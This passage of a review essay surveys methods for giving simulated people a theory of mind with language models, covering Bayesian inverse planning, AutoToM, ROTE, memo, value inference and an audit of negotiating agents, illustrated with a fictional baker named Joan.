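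Having code apply Bayes' rule, instead of the language model, helped weaker models most. With code, the results correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian calculation for all seven models tested, and the correlation reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. Only three of the seven produced a significant correlation when they had to apply the rule themselves.

Another example is closer to what a builder of simulated people needs. Carol wants to choose a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose food four times. Alice could follow her taste only once, when she chose Thai. Illness or a lack of options determined the other three choices. Alice likes both Thai and Indian food, and LAIP gave those two a combined probability of 37%. When asked directly, the language model gave them 5% and gave plain or comfort food 62%. Joan may similarly buy her flour from a mill she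 dislikes because no other mill delivers.

Gelpí and colleagues don't report how much computation their method needs, but testing 20 hypotheses with one model call each would take at least 20 calls for every step the person takes. They warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it only divides probability among the hypotheses it is given. If every proposed explanation of why a 61-year-old woman left a meeting involves her age, the inferred explanation will too.

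### Choosing which mental states to consider

LAIP always considers the same kinds of mental state. AutoToM, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built on GPT-4o, selects them for each question. It starts with a small model that covers only the latest event and only the mental states the question seems to require. The language model proposes values for each state and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the program then calculates a posterior. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or goes one event further back. It decides by the formula

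U = −H − α|M|,

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, |M| is the number of hidden mental variables, and α is 0.02. The program stops once U reaches −0.693, which is the value of −H when two answers are equally probable.

In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM's first model contained the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. It gave a 0.50 probability that she thought the roses were fresh, because it was unclear whether she had seen the damage. After AutoToM added her goal and action, the probability rose to 0.97, since someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged.

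With two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM's lenient threshold lets it stop when it is only about two-thirds sure. It still answered an average of 81% of questions correctly across five tests of theory of mind, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 65% for SimToM, the two-call filtering method. Models that the researchers specified by hand scored 83%. AutoToM used about 11,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and 30 calls per question. When it had to consider all past events, it used nearly twice as many tokens and its accuracy fell to 78%, so including more of someone's history can make the inference worse.

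*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents ThoughtTracing, a method that tracks what one person is thinking through a story or conversation. The language model writes several hypotheses about the person's thoughts in plain sentences. After each new event, it rates how well each hypothesis explains what the person did. The program then copies the likely hypotheses, drops the unlikely ones and has the model update those that remain. This procedure is called sequential Monte Carlo, and statisticians use it to track things that change while they observe them. ThoughtTracing improved on the underlying language models on several tests of theory of mind. It doesn't need correct answers to learn from, which is useful because nobody can look up what a person is thinking. The computation it requires grows with both the number of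 hypotheses and the number of events.

### Writing the whole model from a description

In the methods so far, the language model itself estimates how likely an action is. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use it mainly to write code. Their system, LIRAS, receives a written description and a series of pictures, and works as follows:

1. The language model translates the description into a formal planning language, stating which objects exist, what people can do and what each action changes.
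2. It writes a model of the person, with the beliefs, goals and costs they might have and what they can see.
3. It converts each picture into the same planning language, one grid square at a time.
4. A conventional program plans what the person would do under each combination of mental states and applies Bayes' rule.

On the food-truck scenarios, LIRAS correlated with human judgements at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, reached 0.52 and 0.45 by reasoning in words. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model LIRAS used, reached only 0.01 and 0.23 on its own. To find out where the gain came from, Ying and colleagues had Gemini write the formal model as before but then answer the questions itself, and the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. Gemini could describe the situation well enough but couldn't calculate what followed from the description.

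The results were closer in puzzles where a player collects keys to reach a gem. Under most versions of the rules, o3 matched people about as well as LIRAS, which had a clear lead only when a key could open several doors. LIRAS also needs grid-like pictures and an explicit list of possible actions. The paper reports no cost per question. The language model has to write a new model for each puzzle and retry until the code works, but the inference runs on an ordinary PC.

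At least among models of that generation, making the language model larger doesn't remove the need for such structure. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 to estimate likelihoods within a Bayesian planner. They tested it on MMToM-QA, which has questions about what someone searching an apartment wants or believes. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%. They then trained a small model on simulated household behaviour and used it to adjust the large model's probabilities, which raised accuracy to 81%, compared with 93% for people. All these systems rely on language models from 2025 or earlier, and o3's results on the key puzzles suggest that some of their advantage may shrink with newer models.

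### Learning from wrong predictions

*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a list of its conversation partner's presumed beliefs, desires and intentions, with a level of confidence for each. The agent tests the list by predicting what the partner will say next. When the real reply differs, the agent considers which beliefs or desires would have led to it and revises the list. The researchers tried this in conversations where one person offers the other emotional support or tries to persuade them.

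Suppose Joan thinks Pete mainly wants quiet under his bedroom window. She tells him the council could ban night deliveries and leave the street open to cars, and she expects him to be pleased. He replies that this would do nothing for the children who walk to school. The agent playing Joan should now be less confident in her first idea and consider that Pete might care about safety.

The principle is the same as in Bayes' rule, where a hypothesis loses probability when it predicts something that doesn't happen. But ToM-agent relies on the language model's judgement for the size of the correction, so its confidence levels aren't guaranteed to behave like probabilities. A surprising reply also doesn't show which attribution was wrong. Pete might want quiet after all but be too embarrassed to say so, or he may think the council never enforces its bans. The example of the orange and the apple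 had the same problem, but the calculation there kept every combination under consideration. An agent that rewrites its list after each reply risks settling on one explanation too early. Log-odds are a more disciplined way to update, and a later section applies them to a simulated person's own stance.

### Beliefs about another person's beliefs

To decide what to say to Pete, Joan may consider what he thinks she thinks. Modelling this requires one inference inside another. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, explain why Bayesian networks, the usual diagrams of belief, desire and action, can't express this. A Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables with arrows between them. It can represent what Joan thinks, but when Joan thinks about what Pete thinks, one of the variables has to contain a whole inference of its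 own.

Their alternative is memo, a programming language built for models of people reasoning about people. Its basic words include "knows", "wants", "thinks", "chooses" and "observes". One of their examples concerns Ali, who goes to a bar after work and prefers good bars near his office, and Zoe, who wants to meet him but doesn't know where he will be. The programmer first describes Ali's choice with a softmax rule, then places that description inside Zoe's thoughts:

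`Zoe: thinks[ Ali: chooses(b in Bars, ...) ]`

Zoe then chooses a bar according to how likely she thinks she is to find Ali there. If she also doesn't know where he works, her model of him can include several possible jobs. When she finds him in a bar near City Hall, she can infer that he probably works at City Hall, and look for him nearby the next evening. The programmer can nest "thinks" as deeply as needed.

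memo also rejects programs that give a person knowledge they couldn't have. Suppose Ali is equally likely to be in any of four bars. Zoe's chance of meeting him is one in four, whatever she does. A programmer could carelessly write that Zoe goes wherever Ali is, instead of wherever she expects him to be. In WebPPL, a general language for probability models, an easily made version of this mistake runs without complaint and puts the chance of meeting at nearly 100%. memo keeps a record of who knows what, so it reports an error and refuses to run the faulty program. The role-playing models in the previous section made a similar mistake when they used speech their characters couldn't hear, and no compiler was there to stop them.

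Chandra and colleagues offer memo as a formal account of an adult's theory of mind, and cognitive scientists already use it to model particular situations. Someone still has to write each memo program and choose its numbers, such as how much Zoe minds a long walk. AutoToM builds nested models automatically. As a shortcut, it picks one state of the world that the first person considers possible and treats it as the real world when reasoning about the second person. On questions with four levels of nesting, it scored 55%, above GPT-4o alone (25%) but below the much simpler SimToM (57.5%).

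### Habits and scripts

An observer can predict much of what people do without inferring their beliefs or desires. When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, a driver can predict that they will walk to the other side even if the driver doesn't know where they are going or why. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that everyday behaviour often follows scripts like this one, and that a short computer program can represent them better than beliefs and desires can.

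ROTE is a method that gives a language model a person's movements so far and prompts it to write many Python programs that would produce them. Each program outputs one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a high probability and divides the rest among the other actions, so one unexpected move by the person doesn't rule out a good program. It then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short ones, and runs the most probable to predict what the person will do next.

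In a grid world with walls and coloured blocks, ROTE predicted people's next actions more accurately than a neural network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model asked directly, and AutoToM. It did about as well as 25 people who made the same predictions. Its first prediction took longer than asking a language model because it had to write the programs, but later predictions were fast because it only had to rerun them. The programs also carried over to new layouts better than the other methods did.

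This experiment favoured scripts, because the ten people whose movements ROTE predicted were acting out instructions such as patrolling the grid or moving in an L-shape, so their behaviour did follow a short program. Even then, human predictors did better when the task had a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. A second test is more persuasive. In a simulated household, where agents pursued goals like cleaning up toys and couldn't see everything at once, ROTE again beat AutoToM and the others, though it had to predict only which of 19 kinds of action came next. Forcing its programs into a strict set of states and transitions made its predictions there significantly worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

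ROTE predicts actions without modelling beliefs. Its designers argue that if a belief is just a disposition to act, a program that captures the disposition has captured the belief. But a program could predict perfectly that Joan unlocks the shop at six and orders flour on Mondays, and still not help predict what she'd do after learning that her customers walk, unless it had seen her in a similar position.

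The Bayesian calculation can also include habit as a hypothesis. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person in the fruit example always goes to the basket, whatever they want or believe. After seeing them cross the room, an observer should raise this to about 45%, because someone with that habit would be certain to cross. The probability that they want an orange then falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and the probability that they believe the box holds an apple falls from 0.81 to 0.67. An observer who ignores habits will therefore infer too much about people's beliefs and desires from routine behaviour.

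### When people are not rational

Inverse planning assumes that people do what makes sense to them. The parameter β relaxes this assumption, and the conclusions depend on its value. If β in the fruit example is 0.5 instead of 1, the same walk gives a probability of 0.82 for wanting an orange and 0.65 for believing that the box holds an apple. Baker and colleagues chose the β that best fitted their participants' judgements. A designer who wants to infer Joan's beliefs from her actions has no such judgements and must estimate β another way, perhaps from choices she made when her beliefs and desires were already clear.

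A softmax rule treats mistakes as random and makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Real mistakes often have a pattern. If Joan drives across town on a Thursday to deliver bread to a café that is closed on Thursdays, inverse planning will infer that she thinks it is open. She may know its hours but have forgotten what day it was. This slip looks the same as a false belief about the café's hours, and a simulated Joan built from that inference would say that the café opens on Thursdays. Designers can tell the two apart by asking her or by watching whether she does it again.

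The food-truck study offers little help here, because the researchers dropped five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis when the student's path didn't fit the assumption of rationality. Ying and colleagues list all 78 for their test of LIRAS. This may be one reason why LIRAS matched judgements of desire less closely than the original model had, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

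One remedy is to build the limits of planning into the forward model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) assumes that people plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. An observer can then infer a person's goal even when the attempt fails, because someone who walks into a dead end may have a sensible goal but a short plan. LIRAS uses an extension of this method. The method accounts for errors that come from not thinking far enough ahead, but forgetting, temper and wishful thinking would each need a separate model.

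Replacing the planner with a language model may not solve the problem, even though language models learn from text about people making many kinds of mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and other models with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. Whether the models were asked to predict people's choices or to choose as a person would, they favoured the option with the highest expected value more than people did.

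The same study then tested what the models infer about a person's preferences from their choices. The models' inferences closely matched those of human participants, because people also expect others to act rationally. So the models had learned how people explain each other's behaviour better than they had learned how people behave. This fits the fact that novels, news reports and conversations usually give reasons for the actions they describe.

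Further training can change a model's predictions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. This suggests that the earlier models' excessive rationality came from their training data and is not a fixed limit. But predicting which gamble people take doesn't by itself reveal what they believed about the odds, which is what a designer using inverse planning wants to know.

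When an agent simulating Joan decides what she does, it should reproduce her lapses and inconsistencies. An ordinary language model may make her too sensible. When the agent works out what Joan thinks of Pete, it should assume that he acts rationally, because she probably assumes this too. If Pete votes against the closure he argued for, Joan will look for a motive, such as a falling-out with the council, before she considers that he may have ticked the wrong box.

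## Inferring what another person values

A value is a lasting priority that shapes many choices, while a desire can pass quickly. Suppose Joan left a public meeting early because she wanted to be in bed by nine. That desire was gone by the next morning. If she also turns down a franchise, does her own accounts and refuses a loan from her brother, she probably values her independence, and a designer can use this to predict how she would answer a new offer. Researchers don't always distinguish values from desires. Experiments on negotiation, for instance, often study preferences that the experimenter assigned for a single session.

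Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose list of basic values is widely used, holds that people's attitudes and behaviour follow from trade-offs among the competing values relevant to a situation. A designer therefore needs to know how much Joan cares about her takings compared with, say, her independence or the safety of children.

### Rewards and costs

People often pass up what they would like best because they would have to give up too much to get it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children allow for this when they explain what others do. On this account, people assume that others choose the plan with the greatest utility, which is the expected reward minus the cost in effort, time or anything else they mind losing. As in inverse planning, an observer then works back from the choice to the rewards and costs that best explain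 it.

In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had picked each treat once, so they weren't simply equating choosing with liking. In a second experiment, they knew that one puppet preferred crackers and another liked both treats equally. The cookies lay on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers, since only that puppet had passed up the treat it preferred.

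The effort or sacrifice a choice involves also affects how much it reveals. If Joan signs a petition for safer crossings that someone has left on her counter, she may support it or may only be polite. If she shuts the shop for a day to present it to the council, she must care a good deal. A refusal reveals more when the action is easy. Refusing to sign would suggest that she doesn't care, but refusing to shut the shop would reveal very little. Two-year-olds seem to reason like this too. After two puppets had refused to help a parent work a musical toy, the children judged the puppet that found the toy difficult to be nicer than the one that could work it at once.

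The same behaviour can still fit several combinations of reward and cost. Suppose Joan gets up at four every morning. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, so most observers would suppose that she puts up with the early start for her business. But she may love being up while the street is empty. A simulated Joan built on the default assumption would sleep late as soon as she could, while the real Joan might keep getting up at four.

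### Recovering weights from choices

Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* reviews the idea that inferring what another person values has the same form as inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and searches for a reward function that makes sense of them. A reward function is a rule that gives each action in each situation a number. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists do much the same under the name dynamic discrete choice. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route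 recommendations by 16 to 24%.

Values enter the method as weights. A researcher can write the reward for an option x as

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

where each f measures how well the option serves one value, and each w is the importance of that value to the person. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn both parts from demonstrations. The f terms matter as much as the weights, because two people who both value safety may disagree about what makes a street safe. One of their simulated settings involves drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. There the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the fastest road is usually the safest as well, a driver who takes it hasn't shown which of the two they care about.

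Different weights can fit the same choices. For example, a supermarket offers Joan £200 a week for ten extra hours of baking, and she refuses. A food festival offers her £300 for six hours, and she accepts. She may value each hour of free time at £30. Or she may value an hour at only £10, but need another £150 a week to make up for the independence she would lose by working for a supermarket.

| Offer | Free time matters most | Independence matters most | Joan's answer |
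|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket, £200 for 10 hours | 200 − 300 = −100 | 200 − 100 − 150 = −50 | No |
| Festival, £300 for 6 hours | 300 − 180 = 120 | 300 − 60 = 240 | Yes |
| Local school, £200 for 10 hours | 200 − 300 = −100 | 200 − 100 = 100 | Not yet known |

Both accounts explain everything Joan has done so far, and the first does so equally well with any value between £20 and £50 an hour. The two accounts predict different responses to the school's offer, so an observer who wants to know what she values would learn much more from her response to it than from her responses to more supermarket offers.

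For choices that unfold over time, Rawat and Rust describe a general result. Take any reward function r and change it to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all next situations, γ is the weight the person gives to later rewards, and h can be any function. Maximising r′ leads to the same behaviour as maximising r, because the added terms only move reward between earlier and later moments. One version of r′ uses the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but treats every action as something the person does for its own sake.

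The two functions make different predictions when p changes, that is, when the same actions start to have different consequences. People often run simulations to predict behavior after such a change. A council that wants to know what shopkeepers will do after it closes a street can't rely on a reward function merely because it reproduces what they do now.

Researchers narrow down the possible rewards with extra assumptions or extra data. They may assume they know the reward of one action in every situation, but if they are wrong, the model can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that this can identify the rewards up to a constant.

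Another common assumption is that people's beliefs are correct. If a program assumed Joan knew that her customers walk, it would have to explain her opposition to the closure by something she values, such as a street full of cars. When researchers know what someone wants, they can instead infer what that person believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, in which researchers inferred how much each player thought a serve to one side or the other would help.

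### Values that depend on other values

Even perfect inference from behaviour would miss values that a person has never had to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem. Statistics about other people can solve it in some areas, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard. They work less well for highly personal circumstances and can't work for unprecedented events.

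De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things because those things help them get something else, which lets an observer infer some values from others. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. Apart from any value the vaccine has in itself, its value to her is the difference she believes it makes to her expected outcome. Say she rates flu at −100 and no flu at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected outcome is −10 with the vaccine and −30 without it, so the vaccine is worth 20 to her. If she came to believe that the vaccine didn't work, that value would fall to zero, but she would dislike flu as much as before.

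An ordinary utility function can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because she values her health. A program using inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding and predict that she will keep getting vaccinated even if she knows the vaccine doesn't work.

De Font-Reaulx supports his proposal with argument and findings from neuroscience, not with a test of a working program. The proposal also requires knowing what the person thinks causes what, and it assumes that people's values fit together fairly rationally. The distinction is still useful. A designer might write "opposes street closures" in Joan's prompt as though it were one of her values, and the simulated Joan would then have no reason to change her mind on learning that her customers walk. If the designer instead writes that she wants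 to keep the bakery going and thinks her customers drive, learning that they walk would give her a reason to change her mind.

### Giving a model a value profile

Builders represent values in several forms. One is a standard list, such as Schwartz's ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, someone who values power highly tends to value universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) less. Another form is a set of weights on the issues at stake, such as parking, noise and trade. Free text is the most flexible form. A sentence like "She would rather earn less than answer to anybody" conveys a trade-off and some of its tone, but it is hard to score or to compare with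 a description of someone else. HumanLM, which a later section describes, treats values as one of several mental states that a model puts into words.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested profiles drawn from Schwartz's list. Their prompts began with a sentence such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a short description of that value. They gave seven open models a 40-item questionnaire about values and five questionnaires about behaviour, including charitable giving and everyday habits. The models answered more than five million questions in total.

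The researchers compared the patterns in these answers with patterns from human studies. For the relations among the ten values, the models averaged between 74 and 87 on a similarity scale that runs to 100. For the links between values and behaviour, such as whether those who value benevolence give more to charity, the correlation with the human pattern averaged 0.68 for the best model, Qwen3-235B, and 0.46 for the worst, Llama-3-8B.

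These results are about groups, so they don't show that a value profile predicts what one person will do. The prompts also describe values in much the same terms as the values questionnaire, so some of the first result may come from models repeating the prompt. Someone simulating a real person such as Joan is more likely to have her questionnaire answers than a sentence about her dominant value. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a completed questionnaire, the average correlation for behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. They also cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. An unprompted model was the best stand-in for this group.

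A value profile is also hard to maintain through a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had three open models act as assistants in ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. They steered the assistant towards one of two opposing values, either through instructions or by altering the model's internal activity, and in some conditions had the user push for the other. Without steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When the assistant was steered towards one value and the user pushed for the other, the value the assistant had favoured without steering prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases.

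Instructions often wore off. In one condition, Llama-3.1-8B drifted back to universalism by the seventh turn even though both the assistant and the user had instructions to favour power. Altering the internal activity kept the value more stable, but in some directions it made the models repeat themselves endlessly. Liscio and colleagues measured values with a moderately accurate classifier of the model's internal activity, which they didn't check against human judgement. They also studied assistants giving advice, not simulated people. But a simulated Joan who values security might drift in the same way, and a reader of the transcript would probably think Pete had persuaded her.

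Instructions can also have too strong an effect. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred the weights that language models' replies give to honesty and kindness when someone's cake or poem is bad. They used a model of polite speech that Erica Yoon and colleagues (2020) had fitted to human choices. It has three weights, for telling the truth, for making the listener feel good, and for appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. People who tried to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tended to call it something like "not amazing". When Murthy and colleagues told language models to be informative, kind or both, the weights shifted in predictable directions, but further than in people given the same instructions. A simulated person whose prompt mentions kindness may therefore be kinder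 than a real person who values kindness but hasn't been told to be kind.

### An audit of simulated negotiators

A profile describes only the agent's own character. In a conversation, the agent also needs a model of what its partner values, and when the partner is a real person, researchers cannot directly check whether that model is right. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents negotiate over preferences that the researchers had assigned, so the correct answers were known.

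Each of the 40 scenarios is a negotiation over either a job offer or a supply contract. Every scenario has five issues with five settings each, which gives 3,125 possible deals. Each side has a private table of points that shows how much it cares about each issue. On one issue, the sides want opposite things and care equally. Two others each matter more to a different side, so both sides can gain by trading concessions on them. On the fourth, both want the same setting and only have to notice that they agree. The last issue matters little to either. Each side also has a reservation value, the lowest score at which it should accept a deal.

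Two families of models took turns in the two roles. In half the negotiations, the agents had instructions to describe their priorities truthfully, and in the other half they could mislead. This gave 160 pairs, or dyads. The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked a single model, which they call the reader, 2,880 questions about them. Usually the reader had to say what one negotiator cared about most. The researchers changed one thing at a time while leaving that negotiator's offers unchanged.

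The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of dyads, after about six turns on average, and never broke the format rules. But only one deal in 154 (0.7%) was on the Pareto frontier, where no other deal would give one side more points without giving the other fewer. On average, the two sides' combined score was 20.5% below the maximum possible, and in 76.6% of deals they missed the best setting on the compatible issue.

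Li and colleagues compared these results with deals drawn at random from those both sides would accept. Random deals lost 24.1% of the points, so negotiating helped a little. But the agents did no better than the random deals, of which 1.1% were on the frontier and 24.8% got the compatible issue right. Agents instructed to be truthful still lost 19.5% of the points, so deception wasn't the main cause of the losses.

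The next table shows how often the reader correctly named a negotiator's top priority. In the first row, it answers as the other negotiator, with that side's points. In the next three rows, it answers as an outsider with their own stake in such deals. Guessing would score 20%.

| What the reader receives | Top priority correct |
|---|---|
| Transcript and the other negotiator's points | 51.2% |
| Transcript, as an outsider | 53.8% |
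| The same, with points that match the target's | 66.6% |
| The same, with points opposed to the target's | 51.6% |
| Assertive wording of the target's messages | 52.5% |
| Accommodating wording | 47.2% |
| Target described as senior | 52.8% |
| Target described as junior | 52.8% |

The reader did much better than chance but was wrong almost half the time. It misjudged the reservation value by an average of 23 points out of 100, an error large enough to make an acceptable offer look hopeless. Its stated confidence was barely higher when it was right (0.54) than when it was wrong (0.52).

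### Projecting one's own priorities

The 15-point gap between matching and opposed points shows egocentric projection. The reader saw the same messages and offers in both cases. Only its own points differed, and they contain no information about the other person, so a reader who relied on the transcript alone would have given the same answer both times. The researchers used an outsider for this comparison because a negotiator's earlier moves would not have made sense with someone else's points, and that mismatch might have changed its answer.

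Projection also explains why accuracy was higher when the points matched. A reader that assumes the other person shares its preferences will be right whenever that is true, even if it has learned nothing from the conversation. Li and colleagues conclude that a test whose characters have similar preferences will make a model's theory of mind look better than it is. They recommend reporting separate scores for pairs who agree and pairs who don't.

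Some projection is reasonable in everyday life. Most people like sweets and dislike wasting time, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note, so one's own tastes are a fair first guess about a stranger's. In the audit, the reader evidently gave its own tastes too much weight. The other distractions affected it much less. Changing the tone shifted accuracy by about 5 points, and changing the person's seniority had no effect on accuracy, though it slightly raised the reader's estimate of that person's reservation value.

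The last set of questions tested second-order beliefs. The reader answered as one negotiator and said what the partner thought that negotiator's top priority was. The answer matched the partner's reported belief in 72.5% of cases, although that belief was itself correct in only 51.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. Both sides can see which issue a negotiator has talked about most, so each can guess what the other has concluded from it, even if that negotiator's real priority is different.

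This result is weaker than it looks, because the same model answered for both sides. If it misreads a transcript in the same way each time, its answers will match even if it isn't modelling anyone's beliefs. The second-order answers also matched the negotiator's real top priority in 68.8% of cases, which is not reliably different from 72.5%. The model was given that priority and may have answered as if the partner could see it too, which would be another instance of the curse of knowledge.

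### Human negotiators and the limits of the audit

People also miss interests they share. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators failed to realize that their interests on an issue were completely compatible and settled for a worse deal. Psychologists call this the incompatibility bias. Thompson and Hastie found it to be unrelated to the more familiar mistake of treating a negotiation as a fixed sum, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Thompson and Hrebec, in *Lose lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, add that people sometimes settle for less even when they know their interests agree.

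Li and colleagues see the same bias in their agents, which missed the compatible issue in three-quarters of deals. The resemblance may be superficial, since choosing at random among acceptable deals would produce nearly the same figure. Projection does not explain the misses either, because a negotiator who assumed that the other side wanted the same outcomes would have found the compatible issue at once. The agents seem to have made separate mistakes about how much an issue matters to the partner and which outcome the partner prefers on it.

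More accurate models of the partner were associated with only slightly better deals. When the researchers split the dyads by how accurately the reader had judged the two sides, the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available points and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. They measured accuracy after the negotiations, so this doesn't show whether understanding the partner leads to better deals.

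The audit covers two families of models, and all its results about beliefs come from one reader, though projection appeared regardless of which family played which role. The payoffs are artificial. Joan has no table assigning 35 points to parking, and she and Pete will still be neighbours after the vote. Asking a model what someone wants may also fail to reveal what guided the model's own offers.

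Li and colleagues suggest making an agent commit to a guess about its partner before it sees its own payoffs. A builder could do this for Joan by asking the model what Pete wants before adding her values to the prompt. The simulated Joan might then judge Pete more fairly than the real Joan would. The size of that difference is still unknown, because the study included no human negotiators whose projection could be used for comparison.

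## Representing a person's beliefs and how they change

A simulated person needs beliefs that last from one conversation to the next, depend on each other, and change for reasons the builder can trace. A line in Joan's prompt stating that she opposes the closure because she thinks her customers drive may not be enough once she starts talking to people. If she tells Pete on Monday that her customers drive, and tells a reporter on Tuesday that most of them walk, something must have changed her mind in between, and her view of the closure should reflect the change.

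A memory of past conversations isn't enough to represent a person's beliefs, because people remember many arguments they never accepted. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Belief Engine* that an agent's views can soften because it accepted an argument, drifted out of character, began to echo its partner, or fell back on the underlying model's biases. The transcript can look the same in each case, so someone who reads that Joan came to support the closure can't tell whether Pete persuaded her.

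### From an interview to a belief graph

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulating society requires simulating thought. In their view, builders mostly check whether an agent's answers sound plausible, and an agent can pass that check without stable beliefs. In their example of a simulated town meeting about flood insurance, rural residents, planners, coastal residents and low-income renters all end up supporting the same subsidy plan. The agents talk about equity and resilience but never mention displaced households or lost income from land. A council that relied on this agreement would learn little about what real residents would accept.

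The alternative they propose is called Generative Minds, or GenMinds. It stores what a person thinks as a belief graph, a network whose nodes are the person's concepts and whose arrows are the causal links the person sees between them. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model interviews the person, asking why they support a policy and what they think it affects.
2. It breaks the answers into short causal chains, called motifs.
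3. The program joins the chains into a graph. Each arrow has a sign, for raising or lowering, and a confidence score.
4. To predict what the person would think in a new situation, the program changes one node and recalculates the nodes downstream.

One example comes from an interview about surveillance cameras. The interviewee said that more transparency would help investigations and so reduce crime, and that people worry less about privacy when they know how their data is used. The graph of the interviewee's beliefs therefore has arrows from transparency to crime and to privacy concern. The intervention `do(Transparency = high)` represents a policy that makes the cameras more accountable. It lowers the modeled probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that the person opposes surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2.

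The "do" means that something outside the graph sets the value. If the council published its traffic figures unprompted, Joan might conclude that it is more honest than she thought. If a court ordered the council to publish them, she would have no reason to conclude that. The "do" operation represents the second case, so its effects pass forward along the arrows but never back to the causes.

The example doesn't show how the arrows produce 0.3 and 0.2, but invented numbers for Joan can illustrate this kind of calculation. Suppose she is 90% sure that her customers drive. She sees an 80% chance that she will lose trade from the closure if they drive and a 10% chance if they walk, so she puts the overall chance at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Suppose also that she opposes the closure with probability 0.9 if she will lose trade and 0.3 if she won't. Her probability of opposing it is then 0.73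 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.74. Once she is certain that her customers walk, that probability falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Her low opinion of the council stays the same, because nothing in the graph connects it to how her customers travel.

A graph like this could also help predict a person's answers to questions they have never been asked. Someone who has explained their views on dense housing and public transport has supplied most of the links needed to predict their view of new flats near a station. But the graphs in GenMinds can't contain loops, and people do reason in circles. Joan may disbelieve a council survey because she distrusts the council, and distrust the council partly because she thinks it publishes false surveys.

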